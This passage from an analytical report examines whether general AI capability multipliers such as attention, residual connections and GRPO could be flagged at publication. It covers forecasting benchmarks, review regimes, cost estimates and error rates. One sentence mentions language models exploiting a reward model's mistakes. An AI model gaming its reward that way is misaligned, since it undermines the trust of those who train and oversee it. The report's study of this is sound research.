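*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IdeaForecastBench, which tests predictions about whole research communities. A model reads papers on one of 52 machine learning topics up to a cutoff date and proposes five ideas. Another model checks whether papers from roughly the next four months match the ideas. Each topic has twelve cutoff dates, which gives 624 tests.

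| Share of tests with at least one match | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads recent abstracts | 48.7% | 57.1% |
| Model first summarises recent work | 75.6% | 94.9% |

One likely reason the small Qwen model unexpectedly beat GPT-4.1 is that its ideas were broader. Each test had an average of 313 later papers to match, and a vague idea such as "more efficient reasoning" will match one of them more easily than a precise one. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen's lead came from this. They warn against treating a match as proof of precise anticipation, so even a score of 94.9% does not prove precise foresight.

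Ajith and colleagues tested more precise predictions by giving models the earlier papers that had most influenced a new paper and asking them to write its title and abstract. On a scale where 10 means the same contribution, GPT-5 averaged 5.6, while simply submitting one of the earlier papers averaged 4.3. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals with the choices of human researchers and found that the models reached only 18% of the human level at matching ideas.

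*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. Its test, CUSP, covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines. One type of question asks whether a particular result will appear by a certain date, and describes either a real finding or an altered version that did not occur. On these questions, six models scored between 45% and 53%, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

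The models did much better when they had to choose which of four technical approaches was behind an advance. GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On average, it predicted that advances would arrive 9.5 months later than they did.

The yes-or-no scores may not measure foresight well. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1% on events after its training data ended, but only about 50.3% on earlier events, which it could have read about. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from having to tell a real finding from a slightly altered one. GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models, so current systems may do better.

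### Why these outcomes are not generality

Someone who could predict benchmark results perfectly would still have misjudged some of the six techniques. They would have correctly ranked the older system Moses above the first translation network with attention, and adversarial networks above the diffusion models of 2015, but attention and diffusion later mattered more. A method can also win several benchmarks because it suits one kind of task, which can make it look more general than it is.

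Citations measure attention from other researchers, including those who criticise a technique or mention it as background. The capsule network paper is about as influential as the paper on learning from human preferences, but only the second technique became general. Citations can also miss heavy use. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) notes that researchers may stop citing models that have become part of their standard tools. The same probably applies to techniques such as residual connections, which people use whenever they run a Transformer.

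Scoring proposals by how closely they match later papers favours popular directions. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write proposals that resemble future work. They acknowledge that their score rewards mainstream or incremental research and can penalise an original proposal that nobody pursues within the one-year test period. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their citation data miss papers whose influence comes late. A technique that needs other inventions first, as diffusion did, would look like a failure on both measures.

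Every pair of ideas has a winner, but perhaps only 1 in 1,000 proposals becomes a general capability multiplier. A reviewer therefore can't use a model's accuracy on pairs to estimate how many ordinary papers it would wrongly flag.

### A dataset that would test generality

A direct test would start with a random sample of papers that propose techniques, including obscure ones. Reviewers or models would see only what was available on publication day (the paper, its code and earlier work) and estimate how many unrelated tasks each technique would eventually help with.

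Researchers would need to measure the outcome in two ways. The first is to count the unrelated fields in which people later used the technique, using published code and model descriptions as well as citations. The website Papers with Code, which shut down in 2025, recorded the methods and tasks of many papers, so its archive could provide a start. The second is to run controlled experiments like those on the 51 Transformer variants, but on language, images, sound and other data, and at more than one model size. Both are needed because usage counts would favor fashionable techniques and experiments would miss techniques that depend on later inventions.

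Such a dataset would have to be large because multipliers are rare. If 1 in 1,000 papers introduced a multiplier, a random sample of 10,000 papers would contain about ten. A predictor that identified seven of the ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 35% to 93%. Adding known multipliers to the sample would help, provided that the analysis corrected for their overrepresentation. Counting how many fields each technique reached, instead of classifying it as general or not, would also help.

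Testing language models on old papers raises another problem, because any recent model was trained on text about the Transformer's success. A fair test would require models trained only on text from before each paper appeared. Researchers could instead record predictions about new papers now and check them later, but for a technique like diffusion they would have to wait five years or more.

A smaller test could be run now. Zhao and colleagues published their results on 19 Transformer modifications in May 2026, so the results are not in the training data of models with earlier cutoffs. Researchers could give those models the original papers and ask which modifications would beat the baseline. Because all 19 experiments involved language models, this would test only whether a model can predict which gains will hold up in someone else's code. Holding up there is necessary for a technique to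 be general, but far from sufficient.

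## What existing research reviews look for, applied to the cases

Conferences, companies and governments already review AI research, but not to find general techniques. Their reviews could still catch a general capability multiplier by accident. Whether they do depends mostly on what triggers a review, which might be a worrying application, a commercially valuable idea, a dangerous test result or an entry on a government list.

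### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS required every submission to discuss the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words. In about 10% of the papers, the authors effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable".

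The conference's guidance let authors skip the discussion if their work was very theoretical, or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen". This meant that authors could skip it for techniques that might apply very widely. Papers on theory and optimization made up 17% of the total but about 43% of the opt-outs, calculated from the rates that Ashurst and colleagues report. Among papers on applications, the opt-out rate was only 2%.

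Two papers from earlier sections were subject to the rule: the 2020 diffusion paper and the summarisation paper by Stiennon and colleagues. Both name real risks, but they describe systems whose output people can look at or read, which makes misuse easy to imagine. The inventors of batch normalization or residual connections could honestly have written "not applicable". The Transformer's inventors would probably have written about language, since Uszkoreit introduced it in 2017 as particularly well suited to understanding language, although he also mentioned images and video.

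Authors also had little reason to put much effort into their impact statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the 2020 conference. They regarded the statement as a "burden", although most had spent less than two hours on it.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors report whether they have discussed potential negative effects on society. The accompanying guidelines, still in use in 2025, are even clearer about general techniques. Someone who improves an image generator should mention deepfakes, but someone who proposes a generic algorithm for training neural networks need not mention that it could help people train deepfake generators faster. This exemption saves authors from writing the same paragraph in every paper, but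 it would have excused the inventors of Muon, for example, from discussing its most important effect.

### Questions about capability externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, come much closer to asking about generality. Their questionnaire for safety researchers includes six questions about whether the work also makes AI systems more capable in general. The table shortens these questions and gives my answers for the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. I have tried to use only what readers knew that year.

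| Question | Answer for the 2017 paper |
|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | People can train a system towards goals that they cannot write as a formula |
| How might it speed up general capabilities or the arrival of existential risks? | It could extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no score |
| Does it make progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already study? | Yes: Atari games and simulated robots |
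| Does it help with general goals, such as efficiency, generation, reasoning, planning or following instructions? | Yes: sequential decision making, which is also on the list |
| Do general cognitive ability or education strongly predict skill at the task? | Probably not, for a backflip |
| Does it advance safety along with, or by way of, other capabilities? | Yes |

The answer to three of the four yes-or-no questions is "yes", so a reviewer using this form would have had good reason to flag the paper. The reviewer would not have needed unusual foresight to answer the question about speeding up capabilities, because Christiano and colleagues had themselves written that the method could extend the reach of machine learning.

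Hendrycks and Mazeika also recommend that researchers measure whether their method improves general capabilities, using indicators such as Atari scores or accuracy on ImageNet. But in 2017 this experiment would have found a small or negative externality, because preference training brought no clear advantage on tasks that already had a score. The method's advantage was on tasks with no score, which those benchmarks left out.

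By June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, Hendrycks and Mazeika had cited preference training of language models as an example of a capability externality. They argued that users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences tends to produce smarter models. They advised leaving general capabilities to the rest of the field and working on neglected safety problems, which is roughly the opposite of Christiano's defence of his research.

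The questions work less well outside safety research. The list of general goals also includes classification, prediction, optimization and scalability. All six techniques fit this list, but so do capsule networks, the ten rivals to AdamW and the 19 Transformer modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested. If nearly every machine learning paper gets a "yes", the flagged papers will contain about the same share of multipliers as the whole literature, perhaps 1 in 1,000.

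Authors also have some freedom in how they answer. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for one of their own papers, about text-based games that test moral behaviour. They disclosed that the project had sped up text generation with GPT-2, but left the box for general goals unticked because other tools already gave similar speedups. Their answer may well be right, but the inventors of GRPO could have given the same one, since other methods that needed no value network already existed.

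### Risk levels and misuse

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit group whose members include technology companies and universities. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends that conferences send risky papers to a separate panel of experts from several fields. The panel could suggest removing details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. The guidance also lists six features that might raise a paper's risk level:

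- It makes certain activities vastly more scalable.
- It affects vulnerable communities or involves protected characteristics.
- It is a significant advance in a contentious field.
- It departs radically from common designs.
- It enables the impersonation of people or human abilities.
- Its applications could infringe rights or damage institutions.

The Transformer clearly has the fourth feature, because it dropped recurrence and convolution. A panel in 2017 would probably have looked at it for that reason, but would also have looked at capsule networks. Residual connections, batch normalization and GRPO were small changes to existing systems for uncontroversial tasks, so reviewers would probably not have noticed them.

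The Partnership on AI also suggests that authors should discuss consequences in proportion to the contribution they claim. This rule depends on recognising large contributions early, but reviewers called the human preferences paper incremental. The guidance admits that the rule could also tempt authors to undersell their work. It also expects less discussion when work is far from applications, as with a new gradient descent technique, whose possible consequences are "combinatorially many". I think this is fair to authors, who can't list them all. For a safety reviewer, though, having so many possible uses is a reason to look more closely at a technique.

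*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) analyses when publication helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps those who want to stop them. Attackers gain most if they could not have discovered the technique themselves but are skilled enough to apply it. Defenders gain most if publication alerts them to a problem they had missed and can easily fix.

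Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Software companies can often fix a security flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, but nobody can do the same for people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

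A reviewer using this analysis has to start from a particular misuse. Someone assessing the 2020 diffusion paper could start from fake photographs and ask who would make them and who could detect them. Residual connections had no obvious misuse to analyse in 2015. A general technique also helps attackers and defenders with many tasks, and the balance between them may differ for each task. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out structural effects such as unemployment and military instability, but faster AI development may matter mostly through such effects.

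Two of Shevlane and Dafoe's suggestions would still help with general techniques. Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask which decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". A rule for the whole field would have covered the highway network papers as well as the residual network paper, so it could have caused a longer delay than if Microsoft alone had withheld its work.

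They also discuss assessing strands of research instead of single papers. That approach would have suited normalization, because a reviewer who followed the strand would have reached layer normalization by 2016.

### Laboratories that publish less

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. The restrictions mainly affected papers that could reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed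 to publishing.

This review would very probably have caught the Transformer. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now. A technique that improves many products is worth a lot of money, so a company guarding its commercial interests has a strong reason to look for generality. It can also test a technique on its own large models before deciding whether to publish it.

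As a safety measure, however, the policy has large gaps. Google employees wrote the Transformer and batch normalization papers, and DeepMind staff co-wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences. The other five papers in the comparison came from Microsoft, DeepSeek and university groups. Withholding a paper also doesn't stop the company from using the technique. And a rule that holds back evidence of product weaknesses could hide safety problems from outsiders.

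Six months would have mattered somewhat in 2017, because OpenAI published its first GPT model only a year after the Transformer paper. But techniques also spread when people change jobs. Nolan reports that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, moved from Google to OpenAI in June 2026.

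Secrecy may also have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. According to data Nolan cites, it hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Rivals were offering large sums in cash and shares over the same period, so the publication rules explain at most part of the fall.

Some safety organisations have withheld research for the opposite reason, because they did not want to speed up AI. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Conjecture, a London company, published a policy in 2022 that classed each project as secret, private or public. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on capabilities.

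Secrecy by default doesn't require anyone to recognise a multiplier in advance. A group with such a rule would have held back the 2017 human preferences paper until someone made a case for publishing it. But outsiders cannot check or build on the group's ordinary results, which are nearly all of its results.

### Tests of finished models

Leading AI companies also have frontier safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. Fortune (2026) notes that the framework is a voluntary commitment, although the EU AI Act now obliges leading developers to have such a policy.

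OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports the first "Critical" designation, in September 2026. With the right tools, the model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This triggered stronger safeguards. The reviewers judged what Astra could do, regardless of the techniques used to build it.

OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, and the company now requires a review before a model passes from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule could have applied to DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero,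 but would not have applied to the much smaller model in the original GRPO paper.

None of the six techniques would have triggered a framework when first published, because the models in those papers were too weak to be dangerous. Rules based on training compute have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the EU AI Act, relies on legal compute thresholds. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Training the big Transformer of 2017 took less than 1/400,000 of that.

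Multipliers also weaken such compute thresholds over time, because developers can reach the same performance with less compute and stay below them. Tests of what a model can do don't have this problem, because they measure performance directly.

### Lists of controlled research

US rules on dangerous biology show how a government can review research before anyone has a result. Under a May 2024 White House policy, federally funded work needs extra review if it involves a listed pathogen or toxin and researchers can reasonably expect one of nine outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. In May 2025, a presidential order paused funding for dangerous experiments that enhance pathogens and required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

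The approach works as well as it does because people can name the worrying outcomes in advance and most biologists never try to produce them. The closest equivalent in machine learning to a more transmissible virus might be a method that makes training cheaper, which a large share of researchers routinely try to develop.

Reviewers find the decisions hard even in biology. The Partnership on AI suggests that AI might need something like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. But it notes that the board once recommended removing parts of some research, then reversed its decision after seeing a revised manuscript.

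On October 16, 2026, China proposed an export control list that covers AI directly. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 additions are AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. It also covers some designs for stacked AI chips. These entries depend on a system's data, users or hardware, not on how many tasks a technique improves.

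According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not access through programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases. GRPO, the only one of the six techniques from a Chinese company, would therefore have been exempt from the day DeepSeek published it. The controls can affect a general technique only if its inventors keep it secret and it fits an entry on the list.

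### Between the paper and the model

The table compares what each review examines. The last column gives my judgement of which papers each review would have caught at publication, if it had existed then and applied to their authors.

| Review | Examines | Would probably have caught |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statements and checklist | Applications | Diffusion, 2020 |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika's questions | Technique | All of them, along with most ordinary papers |
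| Partnership on AI's risk levels | Applications and unusual designs | Transformer; diffusion, 2020 |
| Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis | Foreseeable misuse | Diffusion, 2020 |
| Google DeepMind's publication rules | Commercial value of the technique | Transformer, perhaps batch normalization |
| OpenAI's frameworks | Trained models | None |
| China's draft controls | Data, users and hardware | None |

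Reviews that start only once research involves a particular application or a powerful model are the most likely to overlook a multiplier. They can miss general techniques that researchers first test on a small model and a harmless task, especially if the researchers work at a university or for a company that wants to publish. Attention in 2014, residual connections and GRPO were all techniques of this kind.

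The gap can be long. A review of ChatGPT before its release could still have changed how OpenAI deployed it, but by then the method of learning from human preferences had been public for more than five years, and other developers were free to use it.

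## Designing an early flag: signals, tests and error rates

A review that could flag the attention mechanism or residual connections at publication would have to judge the technique itself, not its applications or the strength of the finished model. It would also have to take little effort per paper, because almost all papers would be ordinary. The two-stage procedure below is a proposal based on evidence from the six cases and from techniques that failed. No organisation has tried it, and nobody has measured its error rates. In stage one, a reader uses the paper to answer a short checklist. In stage two, the transplant test, engineers apply the technique to unrelated tasks and measure whether it still helps.

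### Stage one: a checklist

The six signs compared earlier are a weak filter, since most failed changes to the Transformer show several of them. This checklist keeps two of the signs and adds two questions about evidence:

1. Does the technique remove an obstacle that unrelated systems also face?
2. Can the reader write down the central calculation without mentioning words, pixels or any other kind of data?
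3. Does the paper trace a clear gain, in results or in cost, to the technique itself?
4. Could someone try it on an unrelated task with the models and chips that exist now?

A paper gets a flag only if all four answers are yes. Capsule networks fail the second question. Sigmoid attention probably passes all four, so stage two would have to reject it.

Most of the papers to filter out would be ones that apply known methods to a new problem. The first 50 entries in the machine learning listing *Authors and titles for January 2026* (2026) include one paper on predicting cycling race times and another on weather and traffic accidents. Neither would take long to rule out. A new variant of GRPO, also among the 50, would take more thought.

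Two people should answer separately, because conference committees often disagree about the same paper. A language model could do a first pass, but the trained predictor described earlier favoured specialised methods, and this flag is meant to find general ones.

### Stage two: the transplant test

Engineers rebuild the technique in existing systems for three unrelated tasks other than the one in the paper, such as predicting text, labelling photographs and recognising speech. For each task they train a baseline and a modified system at two model sizes. They tune both equally, because Wen and colleagues found that a poorly tuned baseline exaggerates gains. They repeat the final runs with three random seeds, then estimate the compute-equivalent gain at each size.

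If the gain is f₁ at compute C₁ and f₂ at compute C₂, its trend is

k = ln(f₂/f₁) / ln(C₂/C₁)

A k of zero means the gain stays constant as compute increases, and a positive k means it grows. For the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, k was about 0.28. The best optimizers' gain fell from 1.4 to 1.1 while compute rose about 85-fold, which gives a k of about −0.05.

The two sizes need to be far apart. If each gain has a random error of about 10%, the error in k is roughly 0.14/ln(C₂/C₁). Models with 14 million and 125 million parameters, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, differ 80-fold in compute, so the error is 0.03. The two sizes that Zhao and colleagues used, 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters with equal amounts of text, differ only 2.5-fold. The error is then 0.15, and even a trend as steep as the Transformer's would be hard to tell from no trend. But one of Zhao and colleagues'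 two best changes broke down only at the larger size, so techniques that pass with small models should be tested again with large ones.

A technique passes if its gain exceeds the variation between random seeds on at least two of the three tasks, at both sizes, and isn't shrinking towards 1 as size increases. Requiring a gain on all three tasks would have rejected the Transformer, which did slightly worse than convolutional networks on image datasets of ordinary size.

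### What the test would cost

*Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), which describes language models designing and testing new language models, gives median time estimates for small training runs. These work out to 0.4 GPU-hours for a 14-million-parameter model and 19.5 for a 125-million-parameter one. If engineers try 25 settings for each system at the small size and ten at the larger one, and then do the repeated runs, each task requires 82 runs. Three tasks would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, assuming image and speech runs need as many GPU-hours as text runs.

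More thorough tuning takes more compute. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* used about 30,000 GPU-hours to train 2,900 models, or about 2,700 GPU-hours for each of its 11 optimizers, and it tested them only on language.

For large models, Zhao and colleagues needed eight accelerators for about 16 hours per run at 1.2 billion parameters, and 16 accelerators for about three days at 3 billion. Three tasks with three seeds would then take 23,000 accelerator-hours without any tuning. This estimate may be too high, because the same paper reports that a full set of runs at 3 billion parameters takes only 2.5 times as much compute as a set at 1.2 billion, which would reduce the total to about 8,000.

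The table assumes $2 per hour and 2,500 papers flagged at stage one each year. The hours come from different chips, so the comparison is rough.

| Version of the test | Hours per technique | Cost per technique | Cost for 2,500 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, some tuning | 1,600 | $3,200 | $8 million |
| Medium models, thorough tuning | 8,200 | $16,400 | $41 million |
| Large models, no tuning | 23,000 | $46,000 | $115 million |

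Running the small version on everything and the large version on the 30 or so techniques that pass would cost about $9 million a year, a small sum for a government or a leading AI company but a large one for a university. Zhao and colleagues could not afford even the 1,000 or so accelerator-hours needed for eight more runs to check four borderline results.

Staff time could cost more than the chips. In the prompting project described earlier, researchers spent about 103 hours implementing each new idea. At that rate, implementing 2,500 techniques would take around 140 people working full time for a year, unless coding agents did most of the work.

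### How many flags would be right

The following inputs are invented. Of 50,000 papers a year, 5 introduce multipliers. The checklist and the transplant test both have a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is 95% for the checklist and 99% for the transplant test.

| | Multipliers | Ordinary papers | Share that are multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 5 | 49,995 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the checklist | 4 | 2,500 | 0.16% |
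| Also pass the transplant test | 3.2 | 25 | 11% |

The checklist alone would be nearly useless, with over 600 false flags for each true one. After both stages, about one flag in nine is right. Passing each stage multiplies the odds that a paper is a multiplier by the stage's sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 0.80/0.05 = 16 for the checklist and 0.80/0.01 = 80 for the test. Starting odds of 1 to 10,000 therefore become about 0.128 to 1, or a precision of 11%.

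The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 25 | 11% |
| 50 multipliers a year | 32 | 25 | 56% |
| 300 multipliers a year | 192 | 25 | 89% |
| Checklist sensitivity of 100% | 4 | 25 | 14% |
| Checklist specificity of 90% | 3.2 | 50 | 6% |
| Transplant specificity of 95% | 3.2 | 125 | 2.5% |
| Transplant specificity of 99.9% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 56% |

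Precision depends most on the base rate, rising from 11% to 89% across the earlier estimate's range of 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 1,000. Reviewers can't change the base rate, but they can improve precision most by making the transplant test more specific. Higher sensitivity would hardly help. The checklist's specificity mainly affects the workload, since each percentage point adds or removes 500 transplant tests.

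A specificity of 99% may be optimistic. In the earlier replication studies, 1 of Zhao and colleagues' 19 changes and 6 of Narang and colleagues' 51 passed strict criteria. If none of those were multipliers, the specificities would be about 95% and 88%. Both studies tested only language, so to reach 99%, the two extra tasks in the transplant test would have to eliminate most of the remaining false alarms. Some of the changes that passed, such as RMSNorm, did become common, so true and false flags can be hard to tell apart.

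The calculation also assumes that the two stages make independent errors, which they probably don't. A tidy technique that works on any data is likely both to impress a reader and to do well in small, standard experiments. If ordinary papers with a checklist flag passed the transplant test 3% of the time instead of 1%, there would be 75 false flags and a precision of 4%.

### The real number of papers

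The invented 50,000 is close to the yearly number of machine learning papers on arXiv, the website where most first appear. Its machine learning category had 3,460 entries in January 2026, or about 42,000 a year at that rate. But January was the quietest month for computer science in *Article statistics for 2025*. If 2026 had the same seasonal pattern, the total would be about 56,000.

That category is also too narrow. The residual network paper, for example, appeared under computer vision. Computer science had 136,823 new articles in 2025. Screening all of them for the same five multipliers would produce 68 false flags and lower the precision to 4.5%.

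*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions in all subjects nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris attributes the growth partly to AI tools. arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1, but submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, writes that submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026.

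If AI tools produce many more ordinary papers but no more multipliers, false flags will rise in proportion. With 300,000 papers and still five multipliers, the precision would be 2%. AI tools might also increase the number of multipliers, in which case the precision would be higher.

### When a flag could have come

The table gives the date of the first paper that could plausibly have passed both stages. The date of wide use is when a technique came into regular use on several unrelated kinds of task, except for human preferences and GRPO, where it is the release date of the model that made the technique famous.

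| Technique | Earliest plausible flag | Wide use | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, as a component | September 2014 | Late 2015 | About 1 year |
| Batch normalization | February 2015 | 2017 to 2018 | 2 to 3 years |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | September 2016 | 9 months |
| Transformer | June 2017 | October 2020 | About 3 years |
| Diffusion | June 2020 | 2022 to 2023 | 2 to 3 years |
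| Human preferences | September 2020 | November 2022 | About 2 years |
| GRPO | February 2024 | January 2025 (R1) | 11 months |

The flag would have missed two of the original papers. The 2015 diffusion paper fails the checklist's third question because it showed no clear advantage over other methods. The 2017 paper on human preferences passes the checklist but would probably have failed the transplant test, since Christiano's own attempt that year to apply the method to a small language model gave poor results. Later papers would have triggered the flag five years after the diffusion paper and three years after the human preferences paper.

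Some of the other flags would have been incomplete. Batch normalization needed adjustments before it worked on recurrent networks, so it would have failed a transplant test without careful tuning. Even with tuning, the test would have flagged averaging over a batch, which was never adopted in language models. For GRPO, the test would have shown a saving in memory and computation, but results on small models would have given little hint of R1's capabilities.

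The checklist was written with the six cases in mind, so these results do not measure the procedure's sensitivity. The two misses are more informative because both techniques needed something that did not yet exist. Reviewers should therefore repeat failed tests when better models or companion techniques appear. This would add to the cost, and someone would have to choose which failures to retest.

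Testing also uses up some of the time left. Rebuilding a technique, tuning it and training models at two sizes could take two months, a sizeable part of the nine that residual connections would have allowed.

### What to do with a flag

| Response | Cost if the flag is false | Benefit if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Watch uptake in other fields | A few hours of staff time | Early notice that the technique is spreading |
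| Revise forecasts | A few days' work | Better estimates of what a given amount of compute can achieve |
| Start safety work early | Weeks of researchers' time | Tests and safeguards ready before products |
| Warn other developers | Distraction, and publicity for the technique | Time to adapt safeguards |
| Delay publication | Months lost for the authors and the field | Months for others to prepare |

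With the invented inputs, there are about eight false flags for every true one. If reviewers respond to every flag in the same way, the benefit of responding to a true multiplier has to be at least about eight times the harm of responding to an ordinary paper. Watching uptake and revising forecasts easily meet this standard. Four weeks of safety research on each of 28 flagged papers would occupy two or three researchers for a year, which also seems reasonable. Delaying each paper by six months would add up to 14 years, more than 12 of them spent on ordinary papers, so a delay would need much stronger evidence than a flag.

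How much early preparation helps depends on the technique. Two years' notice of preference training would have given researchers time to study how language models exploit a reward model's mistakes before millions of people used those models. Notice of diffusion would have let them work on detecting fake pictures. The benefit is harder to identify for residual connections, because in 2015 there was no particular harm to prepare for. A flag would mostly have helped forecasters see that deeper networks were about to become practical. Regulators who use compute thresholds could still act on such information.

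### Objections to early flagging

Withholding a technique gains little time if someone else will soon find it. Withholding the residual network paper would probably have gained months, and withholding GRPO even less, because close alternatives were already public. This is a good argument against delaying publication, especially when only one group does it, but a weak one against less demanding responses. If other groups are about to publish the same technique, there is more reason to prepare quickly.

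**General techniques help safety research too.** Cheaper training lets academic groups build the models they want to study, and learning from human preferences is a safety technique. Treating every multiplier as a danger would slow this work. A flag should therefore only trigger a closer assessment, which might well end in a recommendation to publish. Safety researchers would also benefit from knowing early which techniques future systems are likely to use.

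**A flag draws attention to the technique it marks.** This objection is harder to answer. A paper on the final list has a 1 in 9 chance of being a multiplier, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a random paper, so the list would be very useful to anyone looking for ways to build stronger models. The transplant test adds to the problem, because the engineers would work out how to adapt the technique to new tasks.

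Keeping the list private would reduce the problem, but then outsiders could not check how often the reviewers were right, and authors could not dispute a flag. One compromise is to deposit each year's list with an independent body and publish it two or three years later. By then most true multipliers would be widely known, so readers could count the mistaken flags and calculate an error rate. Reviewers would still have to decide whom to tell before publication.

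**Secrecy favours large companies.** A company that delays a paper can keep using the technique in the meantime, while universities and smaller firms cannot. Gundlach and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress has already favoured developers with more compute, because the largest gains grew with scale. Delays would add to that advantage. A fair rule would also have to stop the company from using the technique in its products, which outsiders could hardly verify. This is another reason to prefer responses that don't delay publication.

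**Much of the research never reaches outside reviewers.** OpenAI has not disclosed the algorithm behind o1, and Google DeepMind now holds back some of its papers. Automated research could widen this gap. *Language Modeling by Language Models* budgets for 1,590 training runs, ranging from 1,000 models with 14 million parameters to 40 with 125 million. Its median estimate for the total is 16.6 days on one machine with eight GPUs. A company with thousands of GPUs could screen far more designs without publishing them. Avasthi writes that people working with AI tools and agents can now get from one question to the next in days instead of months, so a review that takes two months could fall well behind.

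An outside review of papers can't solve this problem. Companies could run the same procedure internally with less extra work, because they already test promising techniques on several tasks and at several model sizes before using them in a large model. They could record those results and start a safety assessment whenever a technique shows a broad or growing gain, alongside existing checks such as OpenAI's review before a model moves from research to staff use. Outsiders would need access to the records to know whether a company was following this rule, and companies have commercial reasons to refuse.
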